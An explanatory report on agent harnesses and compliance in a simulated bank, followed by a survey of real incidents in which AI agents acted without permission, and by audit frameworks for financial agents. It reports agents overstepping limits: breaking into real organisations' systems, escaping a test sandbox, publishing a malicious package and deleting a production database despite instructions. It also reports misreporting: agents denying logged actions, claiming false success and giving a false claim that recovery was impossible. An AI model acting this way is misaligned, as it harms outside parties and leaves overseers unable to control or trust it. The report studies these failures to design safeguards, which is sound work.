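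| Reviewer | The manual | As in the tool loop, but a second call to the same model must approve each message and each action that changes something |

Search, long history and the reviewer each change one thing about the tool loop, so comparing each with the tool loop isolates the effect of that change. The pipeline barely counts as a harness under de Macedo's first question, because the model decides everything in one reply and sees no results before it acts.

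### A loan withdrawal one day late

One customer signed a loan agreement on 11 October and wants to withdraw from it 15 days later. Under the manual, the withdrawal period starts the day after signing, so it ended on 25 October and the agent should refuse. The customer gives only the signing date, so the agent has to count the days.

When an agent gets this case wrong in the tool loop, it checks the customer's identity, looks up the loan and calls the withdrawal tool. The harness executes the call, so the withdrawal takes effect. The customer then sends a second message, which is scripted and stays the same whatever the agent did, saying that the request is only just over the period and asking for an exception. Typically, according to Huyut, the agent replies that the period has expired and that it cannot process the withdrawal. This refusal is correct, but the action log shows that the agent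 has already made the forbidden withdrawal.

In the reviewer harness, a second instance of the same model checks the withdrawal call before it runs, using the manual and the conversation. If the reviewer counts the days correctly, it blocks the call and returns the reason, and the agent can truthfully tell the customer that the loan stands. If it makes the same mistake as the agent, it approves the call and the withdrawal goes through, as it would without a reviewer. Across all the loan withdrawal cases, agents were right 66.7% of the time with and without the reviewer.

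### Differences between harnesses

The table shows the share of correct cases, except in the last column, which gives the share of violations for all four models together. The pipeline figure in that column follows from the total of 287 violations and the rates Huyut reports for the other four harnesses.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | All models | Violations, all models |
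|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Tool loop | 89.7% | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 9.6% |
| Search | 82.1% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 11.5% |
| Long history | 88.5% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 11.1% |
| Reviewer | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 92.1% | 6.4% |
| Spread in points | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Averaged over the models, the best and worst harnesses are less than 5 points apart. Qwen's results vary far more across harnesses. It was the most compliant of the four models with the reviewer and the least compliant with search. If a bank tested Qwen in the pipeline and then deployed it with a searchable manual, its compliance would fall by almost 10 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness made no detectable difference.

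These results suggest, but don't establish, that the effect of a harness depends on the model. One model can show a significant effect and another none even if the true effects are similar. Huyut therefore tested the interaction directly and got p = 0.07, which means that if the harness had the same effect on every model, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 7% of such experiments. The 156 cases per pair also provide less evidence than 156 independent cases would, because they are four versions each of only 39 situations, and an agent that misreads a rule may fail all four versions of a situation. Huyut also ran each case only once per agent.

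The model accounts for 25% of the variance in the table's twenty scores, the harness for 33%, and their interaction and chance for 42%, using the same method as the earlier harness comparisons. The split for *Harness-Bench* is similar. The harness matters about as much as the model here, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

Two of Huyut's predictions failed. He expected the tool loop to break rules about the order of steps more often than the pipeline, for example by disclosing a balance before checking the customer's identity. Neither harness produced any violations in the cases that tested such rules. He also expected pressure from the customer to increase violations, but the rate was 9.7% with pressure and 8.8% without, a difference within the range of chance.

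### A reviewer that uses the same model

The reviewer cut violations from 60 to 40 in 624 episodes (9.6% to 6.4%), which is one fewer violation for every 31 episodes. Over-refusals hardly changed, at 1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it. Runs with the reviewer used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

Huyut had expected over-refusals to rise, and earlier research on self-correction supported that expectation. So did *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a pilot study in which different models reviewed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers, it wrongly rejected 35% of the correct ones, and accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, which was not a significant gain. A reviewer from another model family wrongly rejected only 2% of the correct answers and raised accuracy to 64%.

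The solver in that study kept its original answer after 15 of 18 wrong rejections, so most of them did no harm. An agent in Huyut's bank cannot ignore its reviewer, because the harness does not execute blocked calls. If Huyut's reviewers had rejected correct actions as often as Tanveer's did, over-refusals would probably have risen sharply.

The difference between the tasks probably explains why they did not. To check a fee refund, the reviewer compares an amount with a written limit, whereas checking a competition problem can be as hard as solving it. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of checking in long tasks, notes that a reviewer can concentrate on one claim and may have different information from the agent, even when both use the same model, but warns that the two can still share blind spots. Huyut's results fit both points. The reviewer raised the share of correct cases from 69% to 88%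 on unauthorised payments and from 88% to 96% on fee refunds, but made no difference on loan withdrawals.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends to stronger models. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a reviewer that checked every call that would change a booking before it ran. The reviewer used the same model as the agent. The share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for individual models are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, so a gain of 12 points is six tasks.

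The experiment by Kang and colleagues also helps show what a reviewer needs. When GPT-5.4 checked its own calls with the same instructions, the gain was 4 points instead of 12, which supports using a separate call. When the separate reviewer had only the written policy and no checklist for each tool, the gain was just 2 points. Removing the conversation from the reviewer's input had the largest effect. Agents then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, because the reviewer could not see whether the customer had agreed. Huyut's reviewer had the conversation and the manual, and a checklist might have improved it further.

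### Why date rules failed in every harness

In every harness except search, agents were right in at least 93% of cases for each of seven of the eleven rule families. Failures were concentrated in loan withdrawals, where agents were right in 67% to 71% of cases depending on the harness, and unauthorised payments, where they were right in 60% to 88%. Both families require the agent to work out how much time has passed.

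The figures for loan withdrawals make the agents look more reliable than they were. The six situations in this family are loans signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier and a mortgage signed 6 days earlier. The first three withdrawals are allowed. The agent should refuse the other three, including the mortgage withdrawal, which the manual never lets it process. Of the 480 episodes, 240 call for a refusal, and agents processed the forbidden withdrawal in 154 of these (64%). These were the only errors in the family, as agents also approved every permitted withdrawal.

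Huyut attributes these failures to arithmetic and argues that no harness can change whether a model can count days. But a model that simply counted badly would also turn away some customers on day 13 or 14, and that never happened. The agents may often have approved the request without counting. The denials also suggest this, because agents could state that the period had expired once the customer's second message mentioned it. Huyut ran the models with reasoning switched off, so they had little opportunity to work out the date before they acted. He acknowledges that reasoning models may do better.

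He also suggests that the reviewer failed on the 14-day rule because it repeated the agent's mistake. This is plausible, but the mistake cannot reflect a general weakness with dates, since the reviewer helped considerably with the 13-month limit. Recognising that a payment is more than 13 months old may require less exact counting.

Models differ widely on calendar problems. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark that includes clock changes and time zones, small open models answered 10% to 28% of 500 naturally worded questions correctly, and GPT-5-nano answered 73%. Counting the 14 days of a withdrawal period is much easier than most of these questions, so the scores don't show how often models would miscount it.

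A more dependable remedy is to have the harness do the calculation instead of the model. It has today's date and can look up when the customer signed, so a few lines of code could block a late withdrawal, just as the harness in the expense claim blocked the €430. A date calculator offered as a tool would help only if the model called it, whereas the check in the harness would work either way. The model would probably call the calculator, since *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to call tools even for questions they could answer directly.

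Writing such checks for a whole manual is harder. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to extract rules from a written policy and turned them into code that checks each tool call. In a simulated airline, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But the final set included only 10 of the 79 candidate rules. One faulty candidate required agents to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the two look-ups needed for authentication.

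### Missed searches and long histories

Agents broke the rules in 9.6% of episodes with the manual in view and 11.5% when they had to search it, a difference that chance could explain. Of the 111 search episodes in which the agent never retrieved a relevant section, 17.1% ended in a violation, compared with 10.3% of the rest. The search tool matched keywords, so the agent could easily retrieve the wrong section when a customer described money trouble without using the manual's terms. Agents handled every case of financial difficulty correctly with the manual in view, but only 84% with search.

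The cases in which the search failed may also have been harder in other ways, which weakens this comparison. Search also helped with some requests, such as those from spouses and other third parties, where agents were right in 85% of cases in the tool loop and in all of them with search, perhaps because two relevant sections are easier to apply than a forty-section manual.

The long history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%, although its entries were harmless and didn't change the rules. Agents also made fewer wrong refusals, so the share of correct cases fell only from 88.8% to 88.5%. In this small sample, the history mainly made agents more permissive. A bank would still be worse off if a wrong approval costs more than a wrong refusal.

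### Denying an action that the log records

Denials like the one in the loan example were common. Huyut instructed two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to look for mismatches between each episode's messages and the actions the agent had executed, and to ignore whether the agent had followed the manual. In 75 of the 287 violations (26.1%), both models flagged the agent as denying an action it had just carried out. The less strict model flagged denials in 41.3% of the violations.

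He then labelled 100 episodes himself without seeing the models' labels or which agent had produced each episode. His labels agreed well with the two models' joint verdict on denials, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. However, he was the only human who checked the models' labels.

Denials were most frequent in the pipeline, where they accompanied 19 of 46 violations. There the model lists its actions and then writes its message to the customer, all in a single reply. In several episodes, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message and refused the withdrawal, but it had already included the withdrawal in its list of actions. A harness can avoid this by executing the actions and returning the results before the model writes to the customer. This would not prevent all denials, since agents in the other four harnesses,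 which do work this way, still denied their action in 23% of violations.

Huyut calls this analysis exploratory and the 26% approximate. He registered it only as a secondary analysis, and two of the models he tested also served as its judges. The scripted message may also have invited denials, because in it the customer asks for an exception as if the agent had already refused. A real customer who had just heard that the withdrawal had gone through would not write that. The actions themselves are not in doubt, because they come from the log. A customer who received such a denial would believe that the loan was still running.

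The agents made the opposite error, claiming to have done something they had not done, in only 0.1% of episodes. This error is common in other studies. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts on τ²-bench. The agent had claimed success in 45% of the failed airline attempts and 47% of the failed shop attempts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Huyut's agents had fewer chances to make this error because their tasks were short and the bank's tools never failed.

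Advani also found that models are poor at spotting false claims of success when they have to work out for themselves whether the task was completed. No judge scored above 0.65 on the measure the Princeton team calls discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Huyut's judges had an easier job because they could compare the message with a list of executed actions. A bank that samples conversations for quality control should give its reviewers the same kind of list.

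### Moderate-sized models and scripted customers

All four models have open weights and are small enough for a bank to run on its own premises, which data rules may require. The results do not show how the strongest models would perform, or how these four would perform with reasoning switched on. The customers were simulated, and their second message did not depend on the agent's reply. The test also used a single manual, which cannot represent the variety of rules at real banks.

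Huyut was the sole author. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the experiment's code and drafted the paper under his direction. An error in the scoring program could therefore have escaped notice more easily than it would have with a larger team, although he tested the program on hand-written examples. He has published the cases, the code and the record of every episode, so other researchers can check the scores without running the models again.

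### Right outcome, wrong process

Huyut mainly scored agents' actions and a few kinds of forbidden message. A bank also has duties about what it tells customers while serving them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these duties in 120 customer-service tasks across banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields, and scored the outcome and the process separately.

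In one example, a customer phones a US bank to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank requires written confirmation of the report. Under Regulation E, the bank must tell the customer that confirmation is required and where to send it. If two agents file identical disputes but only one gives this notice, a check of the bank's records would pass both.

Agents reached the right outcome in 582 of 840 runs, but in 466 of those (80.1%) they failed the process check. The other 116 runs, 13.8% of the total, passed on both outcome and process. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had the right outcome and only 5.7% also followed the required process.

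A single missed requirement fails the whole run. Fixed rules check things such as the order of steps, and a model judges the wording of disclosures and promises. In 329 of the 466 failed runs, only the model judge found a failure. The judge agreed with an expert on 106 of 120 records, and the expert confirmed 83 of the 87 failures it reported. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same records to refine the judge. Some requirements come from company procedures rather than law. One of these sets the order of two insurance look-ups, and agents broke it in 47 of the 466 runs. A failed process check therefore does not by itself show that the agent broke the law.

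DeepSeek-V4-Flash was correct in 85% to 93% of cases in Huyut's bank, depending on the harness, but passed both checks in only 13.3% of *CXBench* tasks. The two tests use different tasks and define compliance differently, and a compliance rate is hard to interpret without a list of what the scorer checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a third set of checks to τ-bench and found violations in 27% to 78% of the benchmark's reported successes, depending on the model and the type of task.

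In *CXBench*, the agent can only draft a request, and the harness submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests directly, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of this drop came from rules that forbid direct submission. Without those rules, the share was 18.3%, which is not significantly different from 20.8%. The confirmation step guarantees that the customer agreed to what the bank submits, but it does not make the agent give the notice that Regulation E requires.

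The two kinds of hidden failure appear in different records. A forbidden withdrawal that the agent denies appears in the action log, while a missing notice can be seen only in the conversation. A bank that checks its agents needs to read both records together, in chronological order.

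## Agents that acted on real systems without permission

Huyut's agents broke rules only in a simulated bank, so no real customer lost money. In 2025 and 2026, other agents took unauthorised actions on real systems. AI companies wrote most of the published accounts of these actions, usually about their own tests.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what Claude had done on real websites and servers. The agents' job was to find resources online, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic sorted the cases into four kinds:

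- The agent exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. When the harness rejected the €430 expense claim, the model proposed the correct amount, but a persistent agent might have split the €430 into two smaller payments. Limiting one tool may not be enough, because an agent can sometimes get the same result another way, as in the cases with the fetching tool.

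According to Anthropic, the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier in the year. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This makes it hard for outsiders to check its judgment of severity.

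### The false tip in Philadelphia

More details of one case became public because the police commented on it. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The agent filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

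The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. The spam label on the police's side kept the harm small, and nothing in Anthropic's harness limited it.

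The model chose to send a tip about a real murder. The harness gave it access to live websites, executed the submission and raised no alarm in time. "Persistence" does not obviously explain this case, because the published account mentions no obstacle for the agent to work around. The agent was doing a task it had invented, which would be harmless on a page of train times but on a police site meant submitting a false report.

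Better training might teach a model to recognise the difference, but that training would have to work on every page the agent could encounter. The harness could instead have let the agent fill out forms but blocked the final submission, or given it saved copies of the pages.

### Break-ins during security tests

The earlier and more serious incidents occurred while companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) discusses two sets of these incidents, which became public in July 2026. In one, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown software flaw to leave its isolated test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the solutions to its test.

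The other set involved Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment run with an outside partner had an open connection. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

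- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

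In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of the models. Krentsel and colleagues quote that view, but Anthropic revised it in September, after its researchers reran the models from partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence each model saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

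The reruns also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism. In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model was the one that stopped attacking. When researchers reran that model, it kept attacking in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic still believes none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The harness made the break-ins possible, and the model's choices determined how far they went. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

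A harness can also give a model too much access by design. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

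In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible and that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

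An instruction in the prompt is only one influence on a model's output, alongside everything else in its context, including the task, error messages and its own earlier reasoning. An instruction that fails once in 1,000 cases would fail about ten times in 10,000 expense claims. Permissions are enforced outside the model. If the agent's database account has no right to delete, the database rejects every delete command the agent sends. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic makes the same argument about its own products. Anthropic says that prompts and training can influence behaviour but cannot guarantee it, so agents have to be restricted by limits on files, networks and the execution of programs.

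Careful instructions can still help. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the models could attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the scope of each exercise and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement such as "You do not have internet access" can be false, as it was in July, and may then lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

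Software limits can also fail, as they did through a wrong setting in Anthropic's case and an unknown flaw in OpenAI's. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend checking that an environment is sealed before each test and giving an agent only the access its task requires. They would also require an agent to stop and report when its surroundings contradict what it was told. The table compares the five incidents, and its last column shows a limit that would probably have prevented the harm in each.

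| Incident | What the agent was told | What it could reach | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | Invent tasks on web pages and do them | Forms on live websites | Block the submission of forms |
| Replit | Make no more changes | The production database | Give access only to a development copy |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Solve a security test | The internet, through a software flaw, and production passwords | Block outgoing connections and keep passwords out of reach |
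| Claude's security tests | It had no internet access | The internet, through a wrong setting | Block outgoing connections |
| UK institute's test | Find data in a simulated network | The internet, by design | Allow connections only to the test systems |

### Approval before an action that cannot be undone

Removing a permission can block a whole type of action, but an expense agent needs permission to pay claims. Rules in the harness can catch some wrong payments, such as those above a limit. The harness can hold other payments until a person approves them. Approval matters most when the firm cannot reverse the action, because a later review can only discover the damage. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems. Lemkin recovered his data only because a copy still existed.

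Anthropic uses this kind of control in its browser extension, which asks the user to confirm certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. When Claude works on its own, an automatic check screens each action before it runs and blocks those that look unsafe.

Approval takes staff time, and people who must approve hundreds of routine payments may stop reading the requests. Krentsel and colleagues advise focusing human attention on decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and delegating routine ones within fixed bounds. They also warn that a firm may not realise it needs approvals until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Listing the irreversible actions before the agent starts work is safer. A firm can also shorten that list, for example by holding each payment for a day before the bank sends it.

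The person who approves an action should see the proposed action and the underlying records as well as the agent's explanation. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

### Why detection took months

Anthropic had records of the three incidents it identified in July well before anyone examined them. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search missed some records, so a fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August.

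Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a reviewer checks a random tenth of all runs and recognises every break-in it sees. The chance of finding at least one of the six is

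1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

The chance of finding any particular run, such as the one in which the agent sent the false tip, is only 10%. Checking every run solves this problem, but an alarm can prevent harm only if it goes off during the run.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the July incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught them, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. This is weaker evidence about future incidents, because the company already knew what these looked like. A monitor designed to spot attacks on computer systems could also overlook false information in an ordinary web form.

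### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a program that monitors its internal security tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The program blocks any such action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now run security tests without internet access by default and verify this before each test.

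These changes focused on security tests, but the October cases also came from other evaluations and internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. According to Сизов, the cut will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

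According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have taken measures such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither is stopping altogether.

A fast way to halt an agent would be valuable in a long attack. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an early alarm and a quick halt could have prevented much of the damage. A quick halt would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because an agent can submit a form in a single tool call, and only a check before the call runs can prevent that.

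Removing internet access makes tests safer but less realistic, and a firm cannot do this for an agent whose job is to act on live systems. The firm can still limit what the agent can reach. For example, an expense agent needs access to the receipts, the policy, the approvals database and one payment tool, and that tool can block any payment to an account that does not belong to an employee.

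## Testing and auditing agents in financial services

A bank that limits what its agent can reach still has to show its managers, customers and supervisors that the limits work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for this purpose, called a Profile. Hsu formerly headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US. The project is sponsored by MLCommons, a non-profit. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has yet reported a completed Profile for a real agent, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

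### A claim that tests can refute

An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment: a particular model and harness, with its tools, permissions, environment and responsible owner. The same product needs a different Profile once it has permission to change live accounts. In the Profile, the bank claims that the agent works reliably within a scope S:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the domain the agent works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. A⁺ and A⁻ together form one axis, so there are four axes.

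The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. At T0 the agent only reads and suggests, and at T1 a person starts each action. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every action that matters. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks anything outside the agent's limits.

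The approval log shows which tier an agent operates at. If staff accept every proposal within seconds, a T2 agent is in practice at T3, regardless of its settings. A bank can test how carefully staff review proposals by planting wrong ones in the approval queue, counting how many staff reject and blocking the rest before they take effect.

An agent's domain covers the use case, data, customers, country and cost of failure. The agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain, then stop, refuse the request or refer it. Hsu and colleagues divide actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. The list starts with reading records and ends with moving money, filing reports to regulators, changing access rights and creating other agents. They also list 55 controls, including prompt instructions, transaction caps, approval steps and isolation from other systems.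 The bank chooses its own controls, and the tests check whether they exist and work.

Each axis determines part of the test plan. The tier determines which approvals, handovers and fallbacks the bank has to test, and the domain determines the data and the correct answers. The two lists of actions show which tool calls should succeed and which should never occur. The controls determine what testers look for in the running system. A single counterexample, such as a documented control that is missing from the live configuration, can refute the claim.

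### An agent that decides credit limits

Hsu and colleagues list managing credit lines among 52 possible uses but do not work through it. Suppose a bank lets customers request a higher credit-card limit in its app. Its policy allows an increase if the customer has recent proof of income, has missed no payments in the past year and can afford the repayments. The agent may grant increases of up to €1,000, and a credit officer must approve larger ones. This puts the agent at T3. The figures in this example are invented.

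| Part of the claim | What the bank specifies | How it tests this |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and approval | The agent decides increases up to €1,000. An officer approves larger ones | Requests for €1,000 and €1,001, and wrong proposals planted in the officer's queue |
| Domain | Personal card customers in one country, asking about their own limit | Requests from a business, from a customer's spouse and about a mortgage |
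| Permitted actions | Read this customer's records, calculate affordability, raise the limit within policy, refer the case, send a standard notice | Requests just inside and just outside each rule |
| Prohibited actions | Open another customer's records, edit income data, move money, raise a limit twice in six months | Two €1,000 requests on one day, and a payslip with hidden text telling the agent to approve €10,000 |
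| Controls | The limit tool rejects larger increases without an officer's approval. Access covers only the current customer | Forbidden calls sent straight to the tool, and a comparison of live permissions with the documents |
| Fallback | The limit stays as it is and the case goes to an officer | A credit bureau that does not respond, conflicting income figures, an officer who is away |

The right class for a limit increase is not obvious, but the closest match is bounded transactions, which are only partly reversible. The bank can lower the limit the next day, but the customer may already have spent the money. A bank that classed the increase as a routine update to an internal record would probably test it too lightly.

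The bank sets its pass marks before the tests. Some are floors, which the agent must meet however well it does otherwise. The bank could require this agent never to attempt a prohibited action and to refer every request above €1,000. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, an attempt counts as a failure even if a control blocks it. This is sensible because a control may fail to block the next attempt.

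An agent that referred every case to an officer would meet both floors but be useless. The bank also needs pass marks for ordinary performance, such as at least 97% correct decisions, over-refusals in no more than 3% of qualifying cases, and the same result when the agent repeats a case. Hsu and colleagues take most of their measures of consistency and robustness from the Princeton study but do not average them. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot to real customers, and warn that good scores alone do not justify deployment.

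A Profile does not cover fairness, explainability or compliance with consumer law. The credit-limit agent could meet every pass mark and still give women smaller increases than men with the same finances. To detect this, the bank would need a separate test, for example with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

Suppose a customer complains that the bank raised her limit a week after she lost her job. To find out what happened, a reviewer needs:

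- the versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the exact input to each model call, including documents as the model received them and any summary that replaced earlier text
- every tool call with its arguments and result, including the calls that the harness blocked
- every approval, with the name of the officer, what the screen showed, how long the officer took and any changes
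- the limit in the card system before and after, and the notice that the customer received.

The logged inputs show whether the model overlooked the job loss or never received the information. Rerunning the agent cannot replace these records, because the agent may decide differently. The harness has to write the log, since an agent's own account can be wrong, as the denials in Huyut's bank showed.

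Hsu and colleagues would keep such material in a Profile Package, together with the test scenarios, pass marks, full records of the test runs and any assessor's report. Digital signatures and hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) make later changes detectable. Each important entry in the Profile also gives its source, which can be a measurement, the live configuration, a signed document or a named person's statement. Entries without evidence are marked as such. If the policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credentials allow changes, the Profile has to record the conflict.

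The evidence has three levels of strength. At level 1, the bank compiles its documents and settings without running anything. At level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The Profile's overall level is the lowest level on any of its four axes. If the assessor has verified the actions and controls but the bank has only described its approval process, the whole Profile is at level 1.

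### Auditing the whole run

An agent can reach the correct limit through a bad process. It might open the accounts of the customer's husband, find nothing useful and then set the right limit. A test that checks only the final limit would pass the agent.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to find such cases. It records every tool call, data access and message between agents, as well as the state of the system before and after the run. The agents see their task, role and tools, but not the audit's rules or checkpoints. After the run, the software compares the record with these hidden rules. It does not rely on the agents' own reports, and it can rescore an old record without rerunning the agents.

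The audit has three layers:

- Boundary compliance covers whether agents used only the tools and data their role allowed, and whether they passed information only to those entitled to it.
- Execution fidelity covers whether they completed the required steps with the right tools, on the right records and without needless actions.
- System stability covers how they cope with hidden instructions in documents, unclear requests and faulty tools.

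The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields. Finance has the most, with 40 tasks on planning, investing, lending and insurance. The tasks are difficult because agents can reach records and tools outside their roles. None of the requests is malicious. In the main tests, a team of three to seven agents shared each task. A team might include a relationship manager, a risk officer and a credit policy specialist. The researchers also wrote five disturbed versions of each of 105 tasks.

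The table shows seven of the ten model-harness pairs. OpenClaw is a general-purpose harness. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and harness | Task completion | Boundary compliance | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
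| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table and scoring formula both give 0.41 for Gemini. Of the models in the table, Gemini completed the least of its tasks but stayed within its limits best. Results also depended on the harness. Both Claude models completed more and complied better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.4 completed more in Codex but complied much less, partly because it took many more actions there.

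Liu and colleagues conclude that completing more work tends to go with more violations. Their scoring produces some of this pattern. Each violation takes 0.15 or 0.30 off the score for its type, to a minimum of zero, and repeats count in full, so a longer run has more chances to lose points. The smaller penalty also applies to calls to tools that were merely unnecessary, so seven such calls can reduce the score for tool use to zero without any danger to a customer.

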